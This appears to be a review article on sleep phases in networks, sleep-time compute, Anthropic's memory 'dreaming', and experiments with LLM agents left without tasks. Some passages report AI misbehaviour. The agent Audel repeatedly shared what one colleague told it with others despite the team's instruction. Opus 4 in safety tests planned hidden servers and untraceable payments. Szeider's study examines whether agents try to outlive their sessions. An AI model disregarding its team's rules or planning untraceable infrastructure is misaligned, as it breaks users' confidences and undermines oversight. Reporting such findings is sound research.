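Storing a few real examples was sometimes much more effective. Networks that kept 0.75 percent of the old data scored 80 percent on the digits, and adding sleep raised this to 86 percent. On CIFAR-10, the same combination reached 58 percent, compared with 39 percent for the stored examples alone. These were small networks for classifying images, so the results are weak evidence about whether a language model would benefit.

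### Sleep between stretches of text

A language model has a different memory problem, because it loses access to text that no longer fits in its context window. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) uses hybrid models that also have *fast weights*, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates as it reads. Fast weights can keep information from text that has left the window, while the ordinary weights stay the same.

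When the window fills up, the model enters a sleep phase, in which it takes in no new text and runs several times over what is already in the window, updating its fast weights on each pass. The system then clears the window and moves on to the next stretch of text. When asked a question, the model must answer in a single forward pass, with no reasoning trace. Lee and colleagues trained the models through the whole process so that the fast weights produced during sleep would lead to correct answers.

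In one test, the models read four strings of 24 zeros and ones, and the system removed each string before the next arrived. The models then had to work out what the first digit of each string would be after 32 rounds of a fixed rule that updates every digit according to its neighbours. Researchers know of no general shortcut for this calculation. The model that read each string once was right about 10 percent of the time, close to guessing. Models that read each string twice were right about 20 percent of the time, and those that read it three or four times were right more than 30 percent of the time.

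Lee and colleagues also tested two pretrained models on arithmetic word problems that were too long for the window and full of distracting details. Extra passes helped more on harder problems than on the easiest ones, which the models often solved anyway. Ouro, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, solved 42 percent of six-operation problems with one pass and 62 percent with four. On eight-operation problems, it improved from 21 to 27 percent.

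The comparison favours sleep because the models with more passes used more computing, and the others could not make up the difference by processing the question for longer. The results show that earlier processing helps when there is little time to answer, but not that it is a better use of the same amount of computing. Establishing that would require a test like the one with two copies of an agent.

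In the word problems, the question came before the long text, so the models could use it to pick out relevant information as they processed the text. The fast weights also started from zero for each new text, so the models did not build up knowledge over days or weeks. Training compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

### Google's sleep framework

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) aim to make what models learn last longer. Google Research's October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*, presents the method as a way for deployed models to keep learning new facts.

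The model has a series of memory blocks, some of which change often and others rarely, loosely like the hippocampus and neocortex. Before a fast block changes, a *consolidation* stage moves what it has learned into a slower one:

1. The system works out the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new parameters to the slower block.
3. It trains only these new parameters, so that the model with the updated fast block still produces much the same text as the model did before the update. The training uses text that the model generates, and includes a reward for continuing a passage as the earlier version did.
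4. It applies the update and clears the extra parameters that the fast block had gained in earlier sleeps.

The existing parameters of the slower block stay frozen during this training, which protects older knowledge. In one test, models learned to translate Kalamang and Manchu, one after the other. Neither language was in their original training. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it gained. A model with three consolidation stages did almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

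Consolidation also improved mathematical reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 73.8 to 79.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only from 68.1 to 69.0 percent on the 2025 AIME.

Behrouz and colleagues call the next stage *dreaming*. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses the same word for a process that reorganises an agent's notes without changing its weights. In Google's version, the model reads some material and writes new training examples about it. While writing, it also activates randomly chosen parts of its network to bring in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the examples that look most useful and a few random ones, then trains a separate copy of the model on each. An example earns a reward of 1 if its copy does better on a test, and 0 if not. The model then trains to produce more examples like the successful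 ones.

In one experiment, models studied a passage and then answered questions without being able to see it:

| | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No study of the passage | 31.9 |
| Ordinary training on the passage | 33.4 |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training examples | 46.7 |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9 |
| Sleep framework without dreaming | 35.7 |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming, and SEAL had already achieved much of it. The framework's advantage over SEAL was somewhat larger when models studied 200 passages together (46.2 percent versus 43.2 percent). It also beat SEAL on visual puzzles, 80 percent to 72.5 percent. However, that test had only eight puzzles, chosen after the researchers filtered out ones that were unsolvable under standard conditions.

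All these models were much smaller than today's leading ones. The method also adds parameters to some layers at each sleep, so a model that slept often would keep getting larger. Although Behrouz and colleagues describe dreaming as free of human supervision, it requires a test of whether the model has improved. For a passage of text, someone has to supply questions with known answers. It is less clear what the test would be for a model learning from months of conversations.

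### Which kinds of replay are undirected?

A developer can decide what replay is for without choosing what gets replayed, so these methods differ in how much the developer directs them.

| | Where does the content come from? | What guides the changes? | What does it leave behind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay and Dyna | Stored steps or a learned model | Errors in predicting reward | New values or weights |
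| Krishna and colleagues | Noise and the trained weights | Nothing | Nothing lasting |
| Tadros and colleagues | Noise, average past input and the trained weights | A fixed rule with no measure of success | New weights |
| Lee and colleagues | Text about to leave the window | An update rule trained to help with later answers | New fast weights |
| Behrouz and colleagues | Text the model generates | A match with earlier output, then test scores | New weights |

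Experience replay and Dyna are directed, even when they pick memories at random, because the programmer specifies both the material and what to learn from it. The sleep phase that Lee and colleagues designed is also directed. It happens before the model has to answer, but it processes a given text in a way that training has shaped for the task.

Google's dreaming is only partly directed, because the model chooses what to write but a test determines which examples affect its later behaviour. It is similar to the email assistant that tidies its notes, except that dreaming changes the model's weights.

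The sleep phase in Tadros and colleagues' networks is closer to undirected activity. No one chose which memories the networks would replay, and nothing checked each change against a goal. But the researchers added the phase to restore old skills, and they searched for neuron firing thresholds that worked well.

Only the resting activity in Krishna and colleagues' networks is fully undirected, since it came from noise and past training and had no assigned purpose. It is also the only case here that has not been shown to benefit the network. The methods that improved performance all used a learning rule to turn replay into lasting changes, and in most of them a training objective determined which changes to make.

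## What do agents gain from processing between requests?

Networks with sleep phases store what they gain in their weights. An agent can instead write notes, either to prepare for questions, as in sleep-time compute, or to organize its records of past sessions, as in Anthropic's dreaming.

### Thinking before the question arrives

Many requests combine material the system already holds, such as a contract or a company's code, with a question about it. Usually the model starts reasoning about both when the question arrives, while the user waits. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, moved part of this work earlier:

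1. The model receives the context, c, without the question.
2. A prompt tells it to draw as many useful inferences as it can and to predict how the question might go. It can rewrite its notes up to ten times. The finished notes form a new context, c′.
3. When the question, q, arrives, the model reads it together with c′ and writes an answer, a.

In symbols, with the subscript showing how much computing the model may use once it has the question:

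ordinary method: T_B(q, c) → a

sleep-time compute: S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a

The aim is to make b much smaller than B.

One test problem shows how processing between requests could help. Two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack of n tokens, and whoever takes the last token wins. From these rules alone, before it sees the question, a model can work out that the second player can force a win whenever n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. When the model is then asked how many values of n up to 2,024 have this property, it only has to count them, which gives 404 + 405 = 809.

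Lin and colleagues made their tests from existing maths problems, using the last sentence of each as the question and the rest as the context. They used 7,500 school-level word problems from the GSM-Symbolic set and 60 harder ones from the AIME competition. When models could use only a little computing after the question, those with prepared notes matched the accuracy of the ordinary method with about a fifth of the tokens. Using more computing to prepare the notes raised accuracy further, by up to 13 percent on the school problems and 18 percent on AIME, for a similar amount of computing at question time.

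More preparation did not always help. On the school problems, five sets of notes written in parallel generally worked better than ten. When models could reason at length after seeing the question, the ordinary method did slightly better on these problems. Lin and colleagues suspect that the notes distracted the models, since many of the inferences in them were irrelevant to the question. One model, OpenAI's o1, gained little even on AIME. The models tested dated from 2024 and early 2025.

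A test on real software showed a similar pattern. An agent had to add features to two open-source programs, and in one condition it first explored the code and studied related changes. With a small budget, this preparation cut the tokens needed later by a factor of up to about 1.5. With a large budget, the agent without preparation did better, because the prepared agent tended to edit more files than necessary. The test had only 33 tasks, and the score measured whether the agent changed the right files, not whether its code worked.

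### Why it matters whether the question is predictable

Notes written in advance are useful only if they cover what the user later asks. To test this, Lin and colleagues had another language model estimate how likely each question was, given its context, and sorted the school problems into five groups by that estimate. The more predictable the questions were, the more sleep-time compute improved on the ordinary method.

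One of the most predictable problems asks how many grapes a man called Yusuf can harvest in two years, given the size of his field, the number of grapes per square yard and one harvest a year. One of the least predictable is about two people who have 199 minutes to walk to a shop. The context gives the time for each stage, but the question adds that they have already wasted 48 minutes on a coffee, which an agent could not have prepared for.

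The predictable questions were also much simpler, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of predictability from that of difficulty. When a model had to answer its best guess at the question, without seeing the real one, it did much worse than with sleep-time compute, so the models weren't just guessing the questions and storing the answers.

### When idle processing pays for itself

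The fivefold saving leaves out the compute used to write the notes. Lin and colleagues counted it in a separate test, in which each context came with about ten extra questions. They assumed a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting for it, because fast responses use hardware less efficiently. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. Sleep-time compute compared less well when there were few questions per context.

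The arithmetic is simple:

cost per question = (idle tokens ÷ number of questions) + (price ratio × tokens per answer)

Suppose a model normally needs 1,000 tokens to answer a question about a contract. If it first uses 10,000 idle tokens to write notes, it might then need only 200 tokens per answer. The table shows the compute used per question, counting an idle token as 1 unit.

| | One question | Ten questions |
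|---|---|---|
| Tokens cost 10 times as much while the user waits: no notes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens cost 10 times as much while the user waits: with notes | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| All tokens cost the same: no notes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All tokens cost the same: with notes | 10,200 | 1,200 |

If tokens generated while answering cost ten times as much as tokens generated between requests, writing notes in advance loses money on one question but saves money with two or more. If all tokens cost the same, it takes thirteen questions to save money. With ten questions, the model with notes generates 12,000 tokens in total and the model without them only 10,000, so the saving at the tenfold price comes from doing the work when computing is cheaper.

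This differs from the test with two copies of an agent, which gives both the same total computing. Lin and colleagues show that preparation can save money and waiting time, but not that a model thinks better when it thinks in advance. Their results with large budgets suggest it may do slightly worse.

Reducing the time users wait can be reason enough for an agent to process between requests. Letta, the company where several of the researchers work, built the method into its agent software. Its blog post *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), which shares the paper's title, describes a pair of agents. One talks to the user and cannot edit the notes that stay in its context window. The other edits those notes in the background, and it can use a larger, slower model because nobody is waiting for it. Developers choose how often the background agent runs.

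### Anthropic's dreaming

Agents also take notes as they work, but each note reflects only what the agent knew at that moment. Over many sessions, a memory store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic released dreaming as a research preview in May 2026 to clean up such stores.

Anthropic's developer guide *Dreams* describes a dream as a job in which a model reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest information and adds patterns it finds across sessions. This usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours. Developers can give general instructions, such as "Focus on coding-style preferences; ignore one-off debugging notes", but instructions to change a particular sentence generally have no effect.

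A developer can start a dream by hand, schedule it or have it begin whenever an agent finishes a task, according to jc-aiwiki's *Memory and dreaming for self-learning agents*, a set of notes on an Anthropic conference talk. In the talk's demonstration, an overnight dream covered seven days of sessions from agents that investigate faults in a company's computer systems. It found that many alerts had come exactly 60 seconds after a surge in processor use elsewhere, which pointed to a badly designed automatic retry. No single agent had seen enough alerts to notice this. The dream also reduced five redundant notes to one and removed a note that the transcripts contradicted.

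The dream never changes the original store. A developer can read the new store and a transcript of the dream, then either attach the new store to future sessions or delete it. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can either review changes before they take effect or let dreaming update memory automatically.

The announcement also reports that Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, saw its agents' completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests of dreaming. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1 to 6 percent or from 15 to 90 percent.

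Anthropic charges its standard token rates for dreams, so a customer who uses the same model for dreaming and answering questions doesn't get the tenfold discount on idle tokens that Lin and colleagues assumed.

### Learning what to write down

In November 2026, Anthropic published a series of memory tests, some of which involved no dreaming, only notes that agents took as they worked. In one of these, Claude answered a series of questions about a database, starting a new session for each. After each attempt, it learned the correct answer and could write a note for later sessions. Memory raised the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026), a Korean digest of the tests.

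Older models used the same opportunity less well, according to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses, whereas Opus 5 usually recorded a rule along with the evidence for it. Sonnet 4.6 also read its notes before fewer than half of its answers. When the researchers told it to read the notes first and test its guesses, its score almost doubled.

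Anthropic also gave several models a folder for notes while they played *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which players collect badges as they advance. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. It had made a separate file for each battle, object and character, and many of these went out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without moving in the game.

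Claude Fable 5 had nine files and four badges at the same stage. It recorded plans, routes and tested tricks, but not things the screen already showed, such as its money or position. Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have won more badges with any set of notes. The comparison shows that keeping everything can waste an agent's time, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in badges came from the notes.

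### Correcting a map

Another test in the same game did involve dreaming. Players have to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system that runs from an entrance in the west to an exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance drops players back onto the road they came from. Claude used the nearby Pokémon Centre as a landmark, but wrote in its notes that the building was east of the mountain when it was to the west. When Claude left the building, it recorded that it had already crossed Mt. Moon, then walked on and fell off the ledge.

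The researchers continued the game from this point in two ways. With the original notes, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times, retreated to a previous town and never reached Cerulean City on the far side. In the other, they first ran a dream, which compared the notes with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. Claude then went straight back to the mountain and eventually reached Cerulean City.

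This is a single case, chosen because the notes contained a known error. It still shows how dreaming can help without new information from outside. The evidence was already in the transcripts, but Claude had misread it during play and then relied on its own note. The system could not have corrected the note if it had thrown the transcripts away.

### Where dreaming helped and where it didn't

For a larger test, Anthropic used about 350,000 files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Opus 5 agents spent up to 128 sessions turning the files into a wiki, a set of linked pages that summarise them. The researchers then asked 25 questions and scored each answer against a list of criteria.

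| What Claude could use | Criteria met (%) |
|---|---|
| Wiki only, after 2 sessions | 13 |
| Wiki only, after 128 sessions | 48 |
| Search only | 53 |
| Search and wiki | up to 61 |

The wiki improved with more dreaming, but even after 128 sessions it could not replace searching the original files. It helped most when added to search, where it also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. But if each session used just 100,000 tokens, the wiki would have to serve 640 questions to save as many tokens as it took to build. The better answers might justify the extra tokens.

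How much a wiki helps depends on whether the answers are spread across several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which drew on several documents, Claude scored 87 percent with a wiki and 73 percent with search alone. In another legal task, Claude could find most of the required facts by searching a single document, and the wiki gave no clear benefit. In a third, the wiki was meant to summarize ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes, but Claude wrote 203 kilobytes.

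There is also evidence that strong models can do without dreaming. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026), a post on the blog of the software company Hatchery, reports tests in which agents searched the complete logs of their past sessions. Dreaming gave strong models no further benefit. Kumar argues for putting off any summarising until the question is known.

The maths problems raised the same issue. An agent that writes a summary in advance has to guess what will matter, which it can avoid by searching when the question arrives. But a summary can bring together facts from many places, which a search may miss or have to collect again for each question. Anthropic's results fit this trade-off fairly well. Both companies were testing approaches they favour, so a comparison by someone with no stake in either would be useful.

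### When memory is worse than none

Stored notes can also make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks and could learn from what had worked before. Partway through, the right tool changed without warning. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times with each kind of memory.

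An *append-only* memory, which keeps every entry in use, worked well while the right tool stayed the same. After the right tool changed, agents with this memory succeeded on 21 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for agents without memory. Agents still retrieved the old notes, which were still relevant to the task, but following them now meant using the wrong tool.

Letting new entries overwrite old ones made no difference here, because the memory recorded only successes and an agent that kept following bad advice had none to record. Zhou and colleagues' own system, TEPA, tracks whether each entry still works and moves it to an archive after repeated failures. Its agents succeeded on 95 percent of tasks after the change, and most of their failures came in the first few attempts.

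The paper gives a condition for when memory does harm:

chance that an outdated note comes up × chance that the agent follows it > benefit from notes that are still correct

If an outdated note comes up in 60 percent of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, the note causes 30 percent of tasks to fail. The other notes would have to raise the success rate by more than 30 percentage points to make up for this.

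In another simulation, users changed their preferences. Append-only memory then scored 14 percent, compared with 84 percent for no memory. Over the whole simulation, even the best version of TEPA did no better than no memory, so storing nothing was the safest policy there.

These simulations used fixed programs in place of a language model so that only the memory would differ. A language model might reduce the damage by noticing that a note no longer works, but Claude fell off the same ledge three times with a wrong note in its folder.

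Dreaming could help here, since one of its purposes is to remove outdated entries, but it can also introduce errors. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) examines what happens when a system condenses a user's words into a note. Someone who says "I'm staying in Leeds" may mean for a week, but a note that the user lives in Leeds leaves out the possibility that the stay is temporary. The paper also cites work by Kwon, who found that condensing can drop words such as "probably" and turn a tentative report into a fact that guides later actions. The email assistant that reduced two late deliveries to "this supplier is unreliable" made much the same mistake.

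The prompt that Lin and colleagues used for sleep-time compute could encourage a model to record guesses as facts. It told the model, when uncertain, to consider the possible conclusions and write down the most likely new facts. In a maths problem, the model can recheck such a fact when the question arrives, but if the fact is saved to a memory store, there may be no sign by the next session that it was uncertain.

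The harm a wrong note can do also depends on where the system stores it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, automatically loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file into every session. An error in that part reaches the model even when it is irrelevant to the task, while an error further down matters only if the agent reads the rest of the file.

*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that the field focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling or discarding it.

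### How much of this is undirected?

Sleep-time compute and dreaming can both run without a user request, but people choose their purpose and the documents or sessions the model reads. Developers can narrow a dream's focus further with instructions.

The model still decides a good deal. The dream in Anthropic's demonstration had instructions to look for patterns in general, and it found the one in retries without being asked to investigate them. Sleep-time compute is more open because the model has to predict what someone will want to know, but it is also more limited because its predictions concern one piece of text and affect only answers about that text. A dream can change the information about their work that many agents use in every later session. Both have a loose objective, so they belong in the same category as the email assistant's nightly tidying, not its supplier project.

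Anthropic's tests suggest that a loose objective works better than a strict rule or no guidance. In the database test, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of their gains from memory under a rule to record only failures. In a test with contracts, the first instructions for building a wiki included too little about its purpose. Several agents overwrote each other's entries in a shared table, and a legal brief based on the wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. The researchers then had Claude study the failures and rewrite the instructions. The new version gave each contract its own page with the terms copied word for word, and coverage improved.

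In that last case, the model helped decide what its idle processing should look for. People still supplied the list of facts that defined success, much as Google's version of dreaming used a test score to determine which examples counted. None of these experiments gave an agent idle time without a purpose, so the gains they report came from preparation and maintenance that people had planned.

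## What do agents do when they are given no task?

Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien in Vienna, tested what agents do without an assigned task in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (September 2025). The agents had tools and a memory store, and could use both as they pleased.

### Eighteen runs without a task

Each agent ran in cycles. During a cycle, the model could plan, write and use its tools, and it finished by writing a private note to itself. The harness then immediately called the model again with that note and the history of earlier cycles. The agent's only tools were the memory store and a way to message a human operator, who could reply but not start a conversation.

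The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and added, "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also explained the cycles and the memory store and ended with "Enjoy!"

Szeider ran six models from four companies three times each, for ten cycles per run. The 18 runs fell into three patterns:

| | Built projects | Tested itself | Philosophised about itself |
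|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The agents that built projects gave themselves a goal almost immediately. One o3 agent chose ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with scent, and some search algorithms imitate them. The agent proposed adding a repellent scent for bad routes, wrote out the algorithm, analysed a case with two paths and wrote a simulation in Python. Since it couldn't run the program, it worked through the code in text and found four bugs.

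Other agents ran experiments on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability. Instead, it first read its notes about itself. It then switched to predicting only the general kind of action it would take.

An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced. "My identity might be better understood as a jazz improvisation than a ship," it wrote. Later it drew a connection to Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof. After the operator challenged the connection, the agent conceded that it tended to prefer attractive connections to rigorous ones, and turned to scientific theories of consciousness. Near the end, the operator remarked that their exchange couldn't be an infinite game because humans are mortal, and the agent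 started writing about how limits give life meaning.

The operator influenced some runs, despite replying only when an agent wrote first. The three models that most often examined themselves also sent the most messages, averaging 5 to 8 per run. The o3 agents, which only built projects, averaged fewer than one.

GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each followed a single pattern in all three runs, and only Grok 4 followed all three patterns. The three models' consistency is unlikely to be luck, even with so few runs. If every model had been equally likely to follow any pattern in each run, the chance of three or more models sticking to one pattern would be about 2 percent. But the settings may have contributed. Szeider kept the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, between 0 and 0.2, and at such low values, runs of the same model tend to start alike. Grok 4 doesn't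 fit this explanation well, because it ran at 0 and varied the most.

No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or its interrupted existence, or tried to keep running after the session. The lack of requests is informative because the agents could easily have asked the operator for more. The lack of attempts to keep running is less informative, since their only means were a notebook and a message line.

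### How the models rated one another's experience

After the tenth cycle, Szeider asked each agent to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Szeider also swapped in other models before asking, so that they rated a history written by another model as if it were their own. Six models each rated all 18 histories, giving 108 ratings.

GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 rated their own histories 1. Opus 4.1 rated its own 5.3 on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 averaged 8.3. The models also rated the same histories differently. GPT-5 gave Sonnet 4's histories an average of 3.7, while Grok 4 gave them 9.3, despite rating its own 1. Across all the ratings, the correlation between models was only 0.23.

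Ratings like these can also change for irrelevant reasons. In Szeider's *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026), agents had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and they rated how unpleasant this was from 1 to 7 as they worked. Some agents had a tool that supposedly restored their "equilibrium" but did nothing. After they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, even though the task was still impossible.

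Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, reports that the model often raised the related concern that it might describe its circumstances positively only because it had learned to in training. So when an agent with no task writes that it feels a "sense of accomplishment", as the Gemini agent did, this is weak evidence that it feels anything.

### Agents that set their own tasks

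Szeider's agents could change only their own notes. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave an agent access to a folder of files, including its own source code. If the user supplied no task, the agent had to propose one, solve it and save a summary for the next run. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model than any Szeider used.

Over several runs with no task, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these exercises are common in the text such models learn from.

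The agent explored its folder only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same files repeatedly. It also repeated tasks because of gaps in its notes. Sometimes it recorded a result but not the task, so in the next run it couldn't tell that it had already done that task. Its choices were most varied when it saved the task, what it did and the outcome together. A user could steer it towards newer ideas, but the agent didn't save this feedback and soon lost it.

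Larger models had more freedom in the AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies use computers and the web alongside one another. In late August 2025, its organisers, AI Digest, gave the agents a five-day goal, "Pursue whatever you'd like to", and published an account under the same title.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed a newsletter of eight articles about AI. Claude Opus 4 played the number game 2048, and Claude Opus 4.1 tried Sudoku and declared 13 puzzles in a row impossible. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote long reports about faults in the platform, but many of these faults were probably the agents' own mistakes, such as clicking in the wrong place.

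The o3 agent spent hours searching its browser history for a shared spreadsheet called the "Environment Matrix". It eventually emailed the organisers, who replied that the spreadsheet had never existed. The agent then created a "reconstructed" version for the others to fill in from memory.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this account, and it isn't fully reliable. In it, Opus 4 makes its first 512 tile in the game 2048 before its first 128 tile, which is impossible because players build large tiles by merging smaller ones. If the spreadsheet story is right, it shows a weakness of projects that agents choose for themselves. A person who had assigned the search would probably have known there was nothing to find. Here nobody was waiting for the result, so the mistake lasted until the agent asked for help.

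### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Two copies of a model can also give each other input. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic connected pairs of copies and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". It described the results in the model's system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model.

The copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence in 90 to 100 percent of conversations. They then thanked each other at length and began using spiritual or poetic language. By the 30th turn, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation and "eternal" 54 times, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

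Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" *attractor state*, meaning one that conversations tend to reach from many starting points. The company says it did not train the model to behave this way.

When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage. The harness may therefore have helped cause that stage by continuing to request replies after the copies had reached a natural end. This matches Bowman's account in *Claude Finds God*, an interview with him and Fish, both of Anthropic. He said that the copies would finish a topic, express gratitude for having discussed it and then drift into bliss.

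One explanation is that a small tendency grows as the copies echo each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to games of Chinese whispers played with AI-generated images, which often end in grotesque caricatures. If each reply were 5 percent warmer than the last, 50 replies would multiply the warmth more than elevenfold. Bowman thought this explanation was about right, because the model seems to have learned in training to be warm, curious and open-hearted.

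Amplification doesn't explain everything. Fish would not have guessed that this tendency would dominate all the others. The conversations also go from ordinary philosophy to speculation, then to something manic, and finally to calm and near silence, rather than simply intensifying.

Opus 4 sometimes drifted this way even when it had a task. In automated safety tests, which gave it a specific task or role, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of conversations. In one test, it started by planning hidden servers and untraceable payments and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

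That figure may not apply to other tests. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported on 1,160 simulated conversations per model, of 24 to 64 turns each. Spiritual statements were rare, with no clear change from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. Anthropic had updated its testing tool in the meantime, and many of the scenarios were extreme.

### How later versions of Claude changed

Anthropic ran 200 conversations with each of several models for the Claude Mythos Preview system card in April 2026, using various phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 percent for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, typically about whether it had experiences. Haiku 4.5 talked mostly about the conversation itself.

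The conversations also ended differently in later models. About a third of Opus 4.1's conversations ended in spiritual bliss, but none did from the 4.5 generation onwards. Most conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 dwindled to exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, but 55 percent of its conversations ended with the copies repeatedly discussing why they couldn't finish. In one, a copy offered the other the last word, but they kept sending messages.

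Some pairs started by inventing a small task or question to work on together, but this structure faded within a few turns. Anthropic describes "a lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective". It also says it is unclear whether the differences between models amount to personalities or are only styles learned in training. Neither Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 nor its later card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on such conversations.

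### Running out of things to say

A single model can also get stuck when it has only its own output to continue from. *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* reports small tests from December 2025. Its author, Strix, is an agent built on Claude that helps a man called Tim manage his tasks.

In a test described in one post, GPT-4o-mini received the prompt "Follow your curiosity. There's no wrong answer" and then ran for 30 rounds with no new input. It kept proposing things to explore but explored none of them. By the post's measure, 47 percent of its output had become repetitive. This fell to 34 percent when the prompt also gave the model an identity with values and a purpose.

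Strix concluded that an identity helps a model keep its output varied, but another of its tests weakens that conclusion. In that test, two different identities produced collapse rates of 47 to 49 percent, no better than having no identity. One identity was 651 lines long and came from an agent that had been running for months, while the other was four invented lines. The identities mainly changed what the model repeated.

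Some models hardly repeated themselves. The tests scored how closely the wording of each output matched the previous one, with 1 for identical text. Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, scored 0.24. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 1.0, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 0.89 after getting stuck converting hours to minutes and minutes to seconds.

The post attributes the difference to architecture. Qwen3-Next is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which selects some of its parameters to use for each token, whereas the other two use all of theirs. But the models also differ in size and training, so three scores aren't enough to isolate the cause. The measure would also miss repetition when a model restates the same idea in new words.

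Even trivial outside input can lead a strong model to produce elaborate replies for many turns. When a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only "hi", Anthropic found that the model commented on the pattern for about seven turns and then started some other activity. Often it told a story that grew over 50 to 100 turns, with climaxes at round numbers. In one story, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi".

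### Headlong's continuous stream of thought

The agents that ran out of things to say had little to respond to. Audel, an agent that runs on the continuous harness Headlong, shares an office chat with a team of software developers. Laude Institute, which built Headlong with collaborators at MIT, described several weeks of Audel's activity in August 2026.

Headlong works as follows:

1. The harness gathers the agent's past thoughts. Recent ones appear in full, and older ones appear as increasingly brief summaries.
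2. It asks a language model to choose the next thought, given the past ones.
3. The model writes some reasoning, a script or both. The harness runs any script immediately and calls the model again until this piece of work is finished.
4. The result joins the stream of thoughts and schedules the next call.

The harness adds a colleague's message to the same stream instead of opening a separate conversation, and the model may reply at once, later or never. When nobody writes, the pause between thoughts doubles from 5 seconds to 10, then 20, up to a limit. A new message removes the pause. Running Audel in the background costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 for 30 days.

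On its first day, Audel sent a colleague an unrequested audit of eight old branches (separate lines of work) in the colleague's code. Ten minutes later, it wrote again to correct its count. Another time, it reviewed two teammates' unfinished branches and noticed that one branch had a specific model's name written directly into the code.

When asked, Audel often told people what it had been doing with someone else, even though the team had told it not to. Headlong makes this likely, because everything anyone tells the agent enters the single stream it uses for every conversation. The team now assumes that everyone will know whatever one person tells Audel.

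The most detailed example concerns Audel's memory. On 5 August, Audel built a background process to find relevant memories and add them to its stream. It worked in a direct test. That night, with nobody talking to it, Audel checked whether the process was receiving its thoughts and found that it wasn't. The process had been looking in the wrong place, so it returned nothing each time. Audel rewrote the code, noticed that its first edit had failed, tried again and confirmed that memories now appeared. The repair took 48 minutes, and the team later added it to the main version of Headlong.

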